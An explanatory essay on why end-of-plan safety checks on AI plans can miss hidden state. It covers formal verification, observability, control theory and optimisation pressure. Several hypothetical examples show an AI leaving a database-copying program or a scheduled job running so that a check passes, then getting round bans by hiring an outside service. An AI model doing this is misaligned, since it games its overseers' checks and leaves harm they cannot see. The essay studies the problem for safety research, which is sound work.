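# Unobserved state that end-of-plan safety checks on AI miss

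## What is a terminal condition on an AI plan, and what can it leave unobserved?

A terminal condition is a requirement that the state of the world must meet when an AI system's plan is due to end. Suppose a company has an AI system move its customer database from an old server to a new one overnight, with a deadline of six in the morning. Customers keep placing orders, so the AI writes a small program that compares the two databases every minute and replaces any differing record in the new one with the old server's version. At six the AI stops, as planned. An engineer compares the databases, finds every record correct and signs the job off, although the copying program is still running. At nine a clerk corrects a customer's address in the new database, and a minute later the program puts the old address back.

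The horizon in this case is six o'clock, when the plan is due to end and any guarantee about it stops. The terminal condition is that the records in the new database match those in the old one. The engineer's comparison is the end-state check, the procedure that decides from the available variables whether the terminal condition holds. Those variables, here the contents of two sets of tables, cover only a small part of the state of the world. The observation map is the function from the full state to those variables. The copying program is latent state, which is anything real at the horizon that the variables in the terminal condition do not show. What the program does at nine is part of the continuation, which is whatever happens after the horizon if nobody intervenes.

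The engineer was right about the records, but correct records don't show that the job has left nothing behind that will do harm. Assuming that they do carries little risk when the record is a customer's address. But some researchers have proposed time-limited plans and formal conditions as a way to use AI systems far more capable than people, and the same mistake with those systems could do much more harm.

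### Proving a plan safe against a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the general framework for such proposals. Testing can reveal unsafe behaviour, but finding none is weak evidence that none exists. OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated for months, for example, and users still got round its safeguards within a day of its release. The paper therefore calls for a quantitative safety guarantee, of the sort regulators expect for aircraft and nuclear plants, rather than tests alone. It builds this guarantee from three components.

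The world model is a mathematical description of what would happen to the world if the AI system took a given action. The safety specification is a formal statement, in the world model's terms, of which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts a bound on the probability that it fails to. For the database, the world model might describe how each command changes the tables, and the specification might forbid the loss or alteration of any record. The verifier would have to show before the night began that the AI's plan ends with matching tables. A terminal condition can be part of the specification, so it can be checked twice, first in a proof about the plan and then by a measurement at the horizon.

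A verifier needs a model of the world because many harms are not visible in a system's outputs. Without one, it can only prove claims about how the system's outputs relate to its inputs. Whether a command hurts somebody depends on what happens in the world afterward.

Under the formal definition, a guaranteed safe AI system has a quantitative guarantee produced by its world model, specification and verifier together. The definition sets a requirement for each. The specification must encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier must provide a proof certificate, a probability bound, a guarantee that holds in the limit of more computation, or something comparable. The world model must cover "all potential future effects" of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification. Where feasible, it should over-approximate these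 effects by including every possible behaviour and perhaps some impossible ones, so that a proof errs towards caution.

Guarantees that fit the definition vary widely in strength. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to level 10 (a proof short enough for people to read and check), with ad hoc testing at level 1, and argue that strong guarantees need level 8 or above. Unlike the open-ended reward that engineers often give a learning system, a specification must also be possible to satisfy completely, so that the system has no incentive to keep optimizing after satisfying it.

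### Why anyone would stop the clock

The definition doesn't require an end date, and the framework allows an AI system to run autonomously and indefinitely. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a finite horizon as an option. Operators deploy the system for a fixed period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it passes verification for another period. Shutting down is sometimes dangerous, as with the controller of a moving car, so the researchers want a trustworthy backup system that can bring things to a safe state in such cases.

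They offer the option because a shorter horizon gives the verifier less of the future to reason about, which makes the proof less complex. A footnote in the same paper shows that confidence in the world model also falls as the plan gets longer. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that provably meets its specification over n steps should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand, that lower bound is about 90 per cent after 100 steps and about 37 per cent after 1,000. The calculation favours short runs, but it covers only the n steps, so it doesn't account for a copying program that does its damage at step n + 1.

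The link between time limits and terminal conditions is plainest in *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the original thesis of the research programme of the same name at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple wants certificates to support statements that typically take this form: if some precondition A holds of a system at time t₀, then the probability that some postcondition B holds at time t₁ lies within a stated range. When t₁ is the end of the plan, B is a terminal condition. This form suits a chain of short deployments, because the postcondition of one period can serve as the precondition of the next. It also lets latent state carry over from one period to the next. If the next night's proof assumes that only the company's own software writes to the new database, that assumption is false from the start, but nobody had reason to doubt it because the records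 matched at six.

### Agents with a time limit

Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, had earlier made time limits part of a much larger plan. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, which davidad wrote in 2022, proposed separating three jobs that a single AI agent would otherwise do together: learning a model of the world and people's wishes, planning against that model, and acting in real time. The term "open agency" comes from Eric Drexler, whose *The Open Agency Model* contrasts agents that have open-ended goals with "agencies" made up of many systems, whose bounded tasks have limits on time and budget.

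In Dalrymple's design, a top-level policy hands out narrow tasks to agents with very short time horizons. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an explanation by Kolly and Segerie that Dalrymple proofread, gives a week as an example for the top-level policy and a minute for a narrow agent. Dalrymple's own post had suggested decades for the top level, so these figures are only illustrations. The reward enforces the limit by turning negative after a set time unless the agent has passed gracefully into a shutdown state, so an agent that learns to score well also learns to finish. If the outcome is unsatisfactory when time runs out, the operators can restart everything.

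Dalrymple's *A list of core AI safety problems* presents this as a shutdown timer in place of a shutdown button. AI systems with long-term goals may resist a button, since being switched off would prevent them from reaching those goals. A timer lets people change course at regular intervals, and it weakens the AI's motive to gather power, because any power it gained would have to be useful before time runs out. Dalrymple adds the condition that the specification must be good enough to keep most people physically and mentally intact until the timer expires. The timer also limits only the AI, so in the database example the company's system stopped at six as it should have, but the copying program had no timer to stop it.

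The same list contains a safeguard that any criticism of these proposals has to take into account. Dalrymple would judge plans on entire trajectories, meaning the whole course of the world and of the system's actions, rather than on the state they arrive at, since otherwise "the ends may always justify the means". Such a specification is stronger than a terminal condition alone. It could require every program the AI starts during the night to have a fixed stopping time, and a plan that broke this rule would fail even if the records looked good at six o'clock. But a finite trajectory also ends at the horizon, so to conclude anything from it about nine o'clock, we need a reason to think that if things go well overnight, they will still be going well in the morning.

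Dalrymple states that reason as a hypothesis. The "Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis" in the 2022 post is that people can find a set of understandable features of finite trajectories such that keeping all of them near zero makes existential safety highly probable. To explain why this might be feasible, Kolly and Segerie report Dalrymple's analogy that you can know nothing about music and still be confident that your hearing is safe if the sound stays below 80 decibels. The analogy works because loud music can damage hearing only through sound pressure, so limiting the pressure prevents the damage. Requiring the records to match does not rule out the copying program in the same way, because the records can be the same whether or not the program is present. It is an open question whether a short list of features could cover every important way a powerful AI's actions might lead to later harm,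 and Kolly and Segerie think it risky to rely on a partial list for decades.

### Where the proposals stand in 2026

In a March 2024 note, Dalrymple wrote that the Safeguarded AI thesis had made the Open Agency Architecture post largely outdated. The thesis centred on an ambitious proposal for a "gatekeeper", an AI-assisted safeguard that would model the consequences of another system's actions and let it operate only within agreed specifications. The hope was to demonstrate the gatekeeper in a domain such as balancing an electricity grid, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only in this way.

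ARIA has since changed direction. In ARIA's November 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple explained why the agency had stopped choosing a team for the programme's machine-learning strand. Leading AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he now thought many of the capabilities the team was to develop would soon arrive by default. ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for that work into mathematical tools for modelling and verification. It later dropped a planned funding round for applications to physical infrastructure and made cybersecurity the main field of application.

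In the revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann also gives a political reason. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely, and that the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient. Ammann has succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, and Dalrymple remains as technical adviser. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme has £59 million in funding, of which £22 million goes to eight projects testing whether AI can help prove production software and hardware secure. The work is due to end in late 2027.

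The time-limited agent that runs large parts of the world under a proof remains a proposal, and its best-known public funder now spends its money on verified software. Dropping the gatekeeper has not resolved the question of what a condition leaves out, because people still have to judge whether a machine-checked proof establishes the theorem they needed. Ammann expects that as machines take over the search for proofs, trust will depend mostly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, and she wants tools that help people find edge cases and hidden assumptions there.

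### Three places where the copying program can drop out

The guaranteed safe AI framework does not require a condition as narrow as the engineer's. Dalrymple and colleagues allow specifications that refer to unobserved variables, and even to counterfactual ones, such as how a group of wise people would judge an outcome. A specification could therefore require that the copying program be gone by morning, even if no instrument could detect it. The framework also requires the model to include relevant future effects. With a suitable specification and a matching model, the verifier would reject the AI's plan. The problem comes from how people write the condition and what they put in the model.

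The definition, however, only requires the model to cover future effects that are *relevant to the safety specification*. If the specification concerns only the records at six o'clock, the clerk's correction at nine is not relevant, and a model that leaves it out still meets the criterion. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a world model need not be complete and that the right level of detail depends on the specification. This is sensible, since nobody can model everything, but it means that an omission in the specification can lead to a matching omission in a model that still meets the criterion.

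The database case can go wrong in three separate ways, which call for different repairs.

A terminal condition can cover the right fact even though no one can measure it. Suppose the company modelled its servers well and wrote into the terminal condition that no program started by the AI may still be running at six. The copying program runs on the old server, but the engineer's access to that server expired at midnight, so the engineer cannot tell whether the condition holds. People in this position tend to check something they can read instead, such as the list of programs on the new server, which shows no leftover programs. Better access would settle the matter. If the verifier had proved in advance that the plan stops the program with very high probability, the engineer would also have reason to be confident without looking, as long as the model was accurate.

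The fact may be absent from the world model. In this version of the example, the model consists of tables and the commands that change them, with no variable for a running program. The model cannot express "no copying program remains", so the verifier cannot prove it true or false. More measurement does not fix this, because even an engineer who sees the program in a list on the screen cannot include it in the guarantee until someone extends the model. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring a system while it runs for signs that the model is inaccurate, and disabling the system if they appear. That would help if the missing thing disturbed something that the model predicts, but during the night the copying program keeps the two databases equal, as the model predicts.

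A fact can also be in the model but missing from the terminal condition. The model has a variable for every program, and the engineer's screen lists the copying program by name, but the condition still requires only that the records match. The verifier's proof is valid and the check passes correctly. Adding one line to the condition can fix this, but the hard part is thinking of it. The choice of what to include arises even in small technical tasks. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of translating a program into another language, where the new program must be equivalent to the old one "with respect to the relevant program state". A person has to decide which state is relevant, and will base that decision on the failures they can think of. A system that searches hard for plans may find other failures, because strong optimisation tends to satisfy a stated goal at an extreme case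 that the people who set the goal did not intend, a tendency known as edge instantiation.

These failures look identical to the clerk because in each one the address keeps changing back. Buying more monitoring would let the company measure a program it had missed, but it wouldn't add a variable for programs to the model or a line about them to the condition.

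## When does passing the check fail to show that the world is safe afterwards?

Passing an end-state check gives assurance about the future only if every passing end state the plan could reach is safe to leave alone. Let s be the full state of the world at the horizon. In the database example, s includes both servers, every program running on them and anything else that could affect the records later. The observation map O turns s into a reading O(s), which here is the contents of the two sets of tables. C is the set of readings that pass, which here are those where the two sets match. R is the set of states the plan can reach by the horizon. S is the set of states from which later harm stays within the harm bound, the amount people have agreed to accept. If the future is uncertain, S can instead require that harm stay within the bound with some high probability.

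A check is sound if passing it guarantees a continuation within the bound. That is the case exactly when every state in R whose reading lies in C also lies in S:

R ∩ O⁻¹(C) ⊆ S

Here O⁻¹(C) is the set of all states whose readings would pass. To prove the claim, suppose first that the condition holds and a plan passes. Its end state is in R because the plan reached it, and the reading is in C because the plan passed. The state is therefore in S. Now suppose that the condition does not hold. Then the plan can reach at least one state that leads to more harm than the bound allows but still passes the check, so a plan that ends there will pass.

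In the database example, R contains a state in which the copying program is still running at six and another in which it has stopped. The tables are identical in both, but only the state without the program is in S. Comparing the tables more carefully wouldn't help the engineer, because any rule based only on the tables must treat both states the same, so it either accepts the dangerous one or rejects the good one. The check would be sound if the engineer added a list of running programs to the reading and required that list to be empty. Alternatively, the company could forbid the AI to start programs, which would take the dangerous state out of R.

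A verifier has only the set of states that are reachable according to its world model, not R itself. With over-approximation, that set contains all of R, so a proof that covers the set also covers R. Because people's behaviour is hard to predict, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model give each person a set of possible behaviours and that the proof hold for every one of them. If the model's set is missing a state that the plan can really reach, the proof does not cover that state, and the check may be unsound even if the proof contains no mistakes.

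### Safe and unsafe states with the same reading

Control theorists have studied a closely related property called critical observability, which came out of work on air traffic management, where a controller has to know at once when the system enters a dangerous state. De Santis and Di Benedetto (2016), in *Observability and diagnosability of finite state systems*, treat a system as a machine with a finite number of states, some of them marked as critical, that produces an output in each state. If the machine could start in any state and the observer sees only the current output, the observer can recognise the critical states only if none of them shares an output with a non-critical state.

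A check can be sound even if it rejects some safe states. When a safe state and an unsafe one give the same reading, the overlap is dangerous only if that reading passes. For example, an engineer who refused to sign off any job without seeing a full list of programs would reject some good work, but would not approve a copying program by accident.

*Critical Observability for Automata and Petri Nets* (Masopust, 2018) shows that the difficulty of testing for critical observability depends on the kind of system. For a single machine, a test can run two copies of the model side by side, letting each take invisible steps freely but requiring both to go through the same visible events. If one copy can reach a critical state while the other is in a non-critical state, an observer cannot tell the two states apart and the property fails. A machine with 1,000 states has a million pairs of states, which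 a computer can search quickly.

Larger systems usually consist of many machines working together, and their states multiply, so twenty machines with ten states each have 10²⁰ combined states. Masopust proves that the problem is PSPACE-complete for networks of this kind, which makes a fast general method very unlikely. Labelled Petri nets model a system as tokens moving between places, and the number of tokens can grow without limit. No algorithm can settle the question for every such net, although it is decidable if either the critical states or the non-critical states are finite in number. These theorems concern the stricter property, so they don't transfer directly to soundness. But anyone examining every state a plan can reach faces the same multiplication of states.

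An observer always knows which state a machine is in if the machine has a single starting state, every event has only one possible result, and the observer sees every event. With a complete log of the night's commands, the engineer would be in nearly this position, as long as nothing else had changed the servers. The log must be complete because even one kind of invisible event can make two states indistinguishable.

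### What a high probability of passing leaves out

A verifier will often prove only that a plan is very likely to pass the check. Suppose the proven probability is 0.999, and the end state is harmful 3 per cent of the time when the plan passes. The probability that the plan passes and is harmful is then 0.999 × 0.03, or 0.02997. The plan fails with probability 0.001, and in the worst case every failure is also harmful, so the total probability of harm can reach 0.03097, or about 3.1 per cent.

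In general, if p is the probability of passing and q is the probability of harm given a pass, the probability of harm is at most (1 − p) + pq. A better proof about the check reduces only the first term. If the verifier raised p from 0.999 to 0.999999, a thousandfold reduction in the chance of failing, this upper limit on harm would drop only from about 3.1 per cent to about 3.0 per cent in this example. The improvement could still be worthwhile, but it would be a serious mistake to read "99.9999 per cent" as the probability of a safe outcome.

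The proof gives no value for q. One way to estimate it is to check whether plans that passed later led to harm. If 100 of them led to none, q is below about 3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Getting that figure below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 harmless plans. This only works if future plans and conditions resemble those in the sample. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly note that a million safe miles by self-driving cars may be a poor guide if human drivers become more aggressive around the cars once they are used to them.

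A small probability also matters more when people run a plan repeatedly. If q is 3 per cent and the nights are independent, a company that passes the check on 30 nights has about a 60 per cent chance of at least one harmful end state. In *Safe AI for CPS* (2018), Fulton and Platzer use similar reasoning about cyber-physical systems, such as cars and drones, in which software controls a physical process. They argue that a safety proof for a car should cover a disturbance even if its probability is only 5 per cent, because it may well occur at some point on a long drive. Their method requires the proof to cover every disturbance within stated limits, however unlikely.

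### Why a longer proof still stops at its last step

The probabilities above assume that the world model is right. The (1 − ε)ⁿ bound allows for a chance of up to ε that it is wrong at each step. Multiplying the chances that it is right at each step, all at least 1 − ε, gives a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that it is right throughout. The real probability of meeting the specification may be higher, because a plan can succeed even if the model is wrong somewhere.

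A ten-hour night has 600 one-minute steps. With ε at one in a thousand, the bound for the whole night is only about 55 per cent. A bound of 99 per cent requires an ε of about one in 60,000 for the night, and about one in 52 million for a year of one-minute steps.

Making ε smaller does not extend the bound past step n. Even with a perfect model, the company could be certain only that the tables will match at six. If it extended the horizon to noon, the proof would have to account for the clerk's correction at nine. But the proof still wouldn't cover a program that waited until one in the afternoon. To rule out later harm in general, the company needs a claim about the end state that covers all later steps at once. Whether a reading can support such a claim depends on how the hidden part of the state behaves over time.

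### Hidden quantities that grow or fade

Rudolf Kálmán introduced the idea of observability into control theory around 1960. A system is observable if its outputs over some period are enough to work out its internal state. Linear systems have a simple test for this. Let x(k) be a list of d numbers that describes the state on day k, and let a matrix A turn each day's state into the next, so that x(k + 1) = Ax(k). Let the reading on day k be y(k) = Mx(k), where the matrix M picks out or combines the numbers that the instruments measure. The readings on the first d days are then Mx(0), MAx(0) and so on, up to MAᵈ⁻¹x(0).

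The system is observable exactly when the matrix formed by stacking M, MA, …, MAᵈ⁻¹ has rank d, meaning that its d columns are independent. In that case, no two starting states produce the same series of readings. If d readings aren't enough to determine the starting state, more readings won't help.

The smallest example of the problem has a state of two numbers: z, the distance of an observed variable from its target, and h, a hidden quantity that does damage if it gets large. Every day z stays the same and h is multiplied by a fixed number g. The matrix A therefore has 1 and g on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and M is the row (1, 0) because the instruments measure only z. MA is also (1, 0), so stacking M and MA gives a matrix with two identical rows, which has rank 1. Observability requires rank 2, so the system is not observable for any value of g.

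Suppose that at the horizon z is 0 and h is 1, and compare g = 1.5 with g = 0.5:

| Days after the horizon | Reading (z) | h if g = 1.5 | h if g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 7.6 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 0 | 57.7 | 0.001 |

The check passes in both cases and would pass again on each following day. If the harm bound requires h to stay at or below 10, h exceeds that limit on the sixth day in the growing version but stays well below it in the fading version.

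Safety therefore doesn't require observability. In the fading version, nobody ever learns the value of h, and this does no harm. Detectability, a weaker condition from control theory, fits this case better. A system is detectable if every part of the state that the outputs cannot reveal decays to zero over time. The system here is detectable with g = 0.5 but not with g = 1.5.

A detectable system can still break a harm bound. If h started at 1,000 and halved every day, it would stay above 10 through the sixth day. Waiting a week before relying on the result would give h time to fall below 10, but if h were growing, waiting would only let it get larger.

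Measuring h once at the horizon would not distinguish the two versions either, because h is 1 in both. They differ in the multiplier g, so the full state s has to include g to determine whether the continuation stays within the bound. Similarly, a leftover program or a debt may be harmless at its current size, but whether it stays harmless depends on the rule by which it changes.

### When a series of readings helps

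The observer can detect the hidden quantity if we change the example so that a tenth of h leaks into the observed variable every day, which gives z(k + 1) = z(k) + 0.1h(k). M is still (1, 0), but MA is now (1, 0.1), and the stacked matrix has rank 2. At the horizon the reading is 0, as before. The next day it is 0.1, so the observer can calculate that h was 1 at the horizon. An observer who doesn't know g can calculate it from a third reading, which will be 0.25 if h is growing and 0.15 if it is fading. A single reading isn't enough to find h or g, because the leak shows up only as a change between readings.

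Whether a check detects an unsafe state can depend on when the readings stop. One of De Santis and Di Benedetto's examples is a machine with six states and three outputs, a, b and c, in which state 3 is critical. From state 2, which gives b, the machine can go to state 1 or state 3. Both give a, so even a complete record of the outputs up to that point doesn't show which state the machine entered. On the next step, state 3 leads to a state that gives b, while state 1 leads to one that gives c. Someone who sees the sequence b, a, b therefore learns that the machine went through the critical state, but one step late.

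If the horizon fell on the middle step, an end-state check would have to be decided just before the evidence appeared, so even a perfect record of everything up to that point would not help. The same was true of the database job, where the tables first showed signs of the copying program after nine.

Sometimes no series of readings is long enough. This was true of the original version of the example, where h had no effect on z. De Santis and Di Benedetto also give a machine that can enter its critical state without the outputs ever revealing it. The six-state machine has a milder case. Whether it starts in state 3 or state 5, it outputs a and then moves to state 4. From then on the two runs can produce the same outputs, so an observer who missed what came earlier can never find out which state it started in. This is frustrating for an investigator who wants to know what happened, but it doesn't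 matter for predicting what will happen next, because the machine is in state 4 either way and has the same possible futures.

Readings can end before they reveal what matters, so engineers who need guarantees that hold indefinitely usually instead choose an end state that the system can remain in.

### End states that a controller can stay in

In Fulton and Platzer's example, a car drives along a straight line toward a fixed obstacle and must stay behind it. A check that reads only the car's position can confirm that the car is behind the obstacle at that moment. A car 20 metres away would pass this check whether it was moving at 10 metres per second or 20. If its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second, it needs 10 metres to stop from the lower speed and 40 from the higher, so it can avoid a crash only at the lower speed.

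Fulton and Platzer therefore begin with a stronger condition that includes the speed v. The distance to the obstacle must be greater than v²/(2(B − d)), where B is the braking power and d is the strongest disturbance that could push the car forward. The control software may accelerate only if the car would still have room to stop after the longest possible reaction time. The condition then still holds each time the software makes a choice, so the proof covers any number of cycles. The proof applies only while the equations describe the car's motion accurately, which Fulton and Platzer check with monitors as the car runs.

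Model predictive control builds the same idea into planning. At every step, the controller plans the next N steps, carries out the first action, and then plans again. To keep it from steering into a dead end just beyond those N steps, engineers require each plan to end in a terminal set. This set must be control invariant, meaning that from any state in it, the controller has a permitted action that keeps the next state in the set.

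Suppose that the controller has a valid plan and has just carried out its first action. It can reuse the remaining actions and add one at the end that keeps the state inside the terminal set. That gives it a valid plan for the next step and, by the same argument, for every step after that. Because of this property, which engineers call recursive feasibility, a finite plan can support a guarantee for all time.

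Finding a suitable set is harder. The smallest one in the tutorial *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (2021) is a single point, the origin, but a smaller terminal set leaves fewer starting states from which the controller can find a plan. *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* (2023) describes control-invariant sets for nonlinear systems as extremely challenging, if not impossible, to compute. An engineer can use a resting point of the system instead, though this may greatly reduce the number of starting states that work. The standard guarantee also assumes no disturbances and no errors in the model. To allow for disturbances, engineers can use a robust invariant set, which the state will not leave under any disturbance within a stated range. Planning into such a set can keep a system within its constraints for all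 time, according to *Adaptive Robust Model Predictive Control via Uncertainty Cancellation* (2022), and the largest such set is straightforward to compute for linear systems whose rules don't change.

A terminal condition on an AI plan resembles a terminal set in control theory, but an AI system that shuts down at the horizon can't act afterwards. Control invariance means only that some action will keep the system safe, so it relies on a controller still being there to take that action. A car moving toward the obstacle will crash if nobody brakes, even if it satisfies the braking condition. When a plan ends, the state has to stay within the harm bound without further intervention, under the influence of whatever the plan left running. Control theorists call a set positively invariant if a state that starts in it stays in it without intervention. The check is sound if every reachable state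 that passes it lies in a positively invariant set whose states are all within the harm bound.

The other difference concerns the state information available to the controller, which the basic theory assumes is complete. When measurements are incomplete, the controller can estimate the state, but engineers then have to allow for the estimation error. In *Adaptive Output Feedback MPC with Guaranteed Stability and Robustness* (2025), the terminal set has to contain a whole region around the estimated state, and also the region at the next step after the new estimation error is added. This requires a limit on the size of that error.

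The growing quantity h shows what goes wrong without such a limit. An engineer whose model contained only z could prove, correctly within that model, that the set containing only z = 0 is invariant, and the observed variable would stay on target forever. But h grows by half each day, so it stays bounded only if it starts at exactly zero, and the readings are the same whether h is zero or not.

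## Why would a search for plans favour end states with hidden harm?

An unsound check does little damage if harmful plans that pass it are rare and nothing selects for them. If one passing plan in a hundred leaves a harmful program running, a company that picked a passing plan at random would get a harmful plan 1 per cent of the time. But an AI planner usually compares many plans and picks the one with the best score, so the company may get a harmful plan far more often.

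### Extreme ways of reaching a goal

The idea of edge instantiation comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Edge instantiation* argues that for most goals people could write down or teach, the highest-scoring plan lies at a "weird extreme" of the possible solutions. His first example is Bill Hibbard's suggestion that AI systems could have the goal of making people smile, which they would learn from pictures. Yudkowsky replied that such a system would fill space with tiny molecular smiley faces, because the goal doesn't mention size and more faces fit if each one is smaller. He credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the general observation that maximising some aspects of a solution tends to push the unconstrained aspects to extreme values.

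This is a worse problem than the vagueness of "smile". A system that chose at random among the things the word covers might surprise us, but it wouldn't reliably pick the strangest one.

In another of Yudkowsky's examples, someone tells an AI to fill a cauldron. If more water scores higher, the AI floods the building. Even if the goal instead scores 1 when the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise, the AI can raise the probability of success from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent by creating sub-agents that keep refilling the cauldron, in case one of them breaks or something removes the water. This increases the expected score, even though the score itself can't go above 1.

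A terminal condition is a goal of this kind. Suppose the AI in the database example looks for the plan most likely to leave matching records at six. If the plan stops the copying program at 5:55 to leave time for tidying up, there is a small chance that an order will arrive before six and spoil the match. Letting the program run past six removes almost all of that risk. A program that switched itself off at 6:01 would pass just as often, but the condition doesn't reward the AI for adding the shutdown command, and leaving it out saves a little work.

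Yudkowsky assumes in this argument that a capable system won't automatically care what people meant by a goal, and that human values are too complex to write down in full. If people could write down everything they cared about, the plan with the highest score would be good by their standards, however strange it looked.

### How a larger search raises the odds

Suppose that the AI generates plans at random, discards those that fail the check and chooses whichever of the n remaining plans takes the least work. Suppose also that one per cent of passing plans leave harmful state, and that each of these takes less work than any clean plan because it skips the clean-up. The AI then chooses a clean plan only if all n are clean, which has probability 0.99ⁿ, so it chooses a harmful plan with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

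The saving need not be so reliable. Suppose instead that clean plans cost between £100 and £200, with every amount equally likely, while harmful ones cost between £90 and £190. Harmful plans are now only £10 cheaper on average, and many clean plans cost less than many harmful ones. The table compares both cases with one in which leaving things behind saves nothing:

| Passing plans compared | Harmful plans always cheaper | Harmful plans £10 cheaper on average | No saving |
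|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 2.0% | 1% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 10.4% | 1% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 40.0% | 1% |

If leaving things behind saves no resources, a larger search leaves the risk at 1 per cent. If it uses more resources, the search favours clean plans. Selection therefore raises the risk only when leftover state is correlated with something the search rewards, such as using fewer resources or having a better chance of passing the check. This is likely to be common, since clean-up usually takes time and the check doesn't reward it. An AI can also leave things behind without having any goal that extends past the horizon, for instance because it runs out of time.

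*Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* makes a similar argument about choosing between descriptions of whole possible futures. A "siren world" is a future that passes human inspection while containing terrible things. In the post's first example, a malicious AI designs such a world. The argument also works without the AI, because an unrestricted search will eventually find siren worlds if they are among the possibilities.

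The same post gives a reason to expect siren worlds to be rare. A siren world must contain both the harm and a vast apparatus to conceal it, so good futures should be simpler and more numerous. This is less reassuring when a check covers only a few variables, because harm outside those variables doesn't need to be concealed. The engineer compares only the tables, for example, so the copying program would be missed even if nothing hid it.

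### When an objective leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that under certain conditions, maximising an incomplete objective eventually does harm. They describe the world by a list of attributes and assume that a person always wants more of each. A shared constraint limits the levels the attributes can reach together, and each attribute has a minimum value. A robot maximises a proxy, an objective that rises with every attribute it includes but leaves out at least one that the person cares about.

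Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor there. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and use the room this frees under the constraint to raise an attribute in the proxy. The proxy would then increase, so the state could not have been final.

In the model's example, a recommendation system affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The person values the sum of these four attributes, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. If we set each attribute's floor at zero, the best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that maximises only revenue plus engagement ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1.

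That loss is moderate, but the second theorem gives conditions under which losses have no limit. It requires that, for any level of utility, the possible states at least that good form a compact set. Roughly, this means that changing the world too far in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. If this holds and an omitted attribute can fall low enough, maximising the proxy eventually drives utility down to any level you name. If compactness fails, harm is no longer guaranteed, because at least one proxy can keep rising while utility repeatedly returns to an acceptable level. The theorem also assumes that utility and the constraint are continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, that the proxy is continuous and strictly increasing in the attributes it includes, and that the robot increases the proxy as far as possible.

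Some of these assumptions fit a pass-or-fail terminal condition. Such a condition omits attributes, and resources are limited because the AI can't spend the same hour both checking records and removing programs. How low the floor is depends on the job. A wrong address is a small loss, but a very capable system could leave behind something that does enormous harm. Compactness is harder to judge, though it is plausible where each extra gain is worth less than the one before.

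But the proxy is not strictly increasing. Once the records match, the score cannot rise further, so taking resources from an omitted attribute gains nothing and the proof fails. So the theorem does not cover a pass-or-fail condition on its own.

The mechanism in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof returns whenever something else ranks the plans that pass the check. If the company takes the cheapest passing plan, saving more money always improves a plan's rank, while the condition only sets a minimum quality for the records. Skipping the clean-up saves resources and so raises the plan's rank, which is the same trade as in the proof. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the harm disappears if the robot must keep every omitted attribute at its starting value and the proxy reflects the person's real preferences over the rest. They acknowledge that this is hard to require for a large and unknown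 set of attributes.

Adding the missing attributes to the objective isn't always enough either. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, report a criticism by Neth that the earlier theorem considers only objectives that omit attributes. They study objectives that include every attribute but trade them off differently from the way people do. When the possible states are bounded, maximising such an objective still leads to a point on the Pareto frontier, where no attribute can rise unless another falls. But if people place a very low value on some point of that frontier, some objective of this kind leads to it. For example, an AI running a restaurant might have an objective that includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, yet give up satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

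In another example from Cross and colleagues, an agent controls a railway junction with two switches, which have four possible settings. Its values match people's exactly for three of them, but it gives its highest score to the fourth, which makes two trains crash. A test on a randomly chosen setting would find agreement three times out of four. In larger worlds, a single wrongly valued state can also be enough to cause this kind of failure if people don't consider any state perfect. An end-state check can therefore look accurate on a random sample of plans and still fail, because a search for the highest score can select the state that the check gets wrong. The proofs show only that such objectives exist, not that training is likely to produce them.

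### Why forbidding one leftover can produce another

If people notice that a plan leaves a program running, forbidding running programs may not solve the problem for long. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, a companion to the article on edge instantiation, explains that when people add a penalty that covers the best plan, the next-best plan is often a similar one that the penalty just misses. Similar plans are likely to score well for the same reason the forbidden plan did.

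The article imagines an AI whose goal is human happiness and which plans to give people heroin. The programmers penalise heroin, so it turns to cocaine. They penalise every drug on the official list, and it starts thinking about how to invent a new one. When they forbid it to administer any mind-altering drug, it plans to build a separate machine to do so. They extend the ban to machines, and it plans to pay people instead.

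The same thing can happen to the terminal condition. Suppose the company requires that no program started by the AI is running at six. The AI can meet this requirement with a scheduled job, which makes the operating system start a copying program at 50 seconds past every minute. Each run takes two seconds, so no copying program is running at exactly six o'clock. The tables match at that moment, but the schedule is still there and will undo the clerk's correction after nine. If the company then forbids scheduled jobs on its servers, the AI can hire an outside service that connects from its own computers and copies the records. The servers now have no leftover program or schedule, but the address still changes back.

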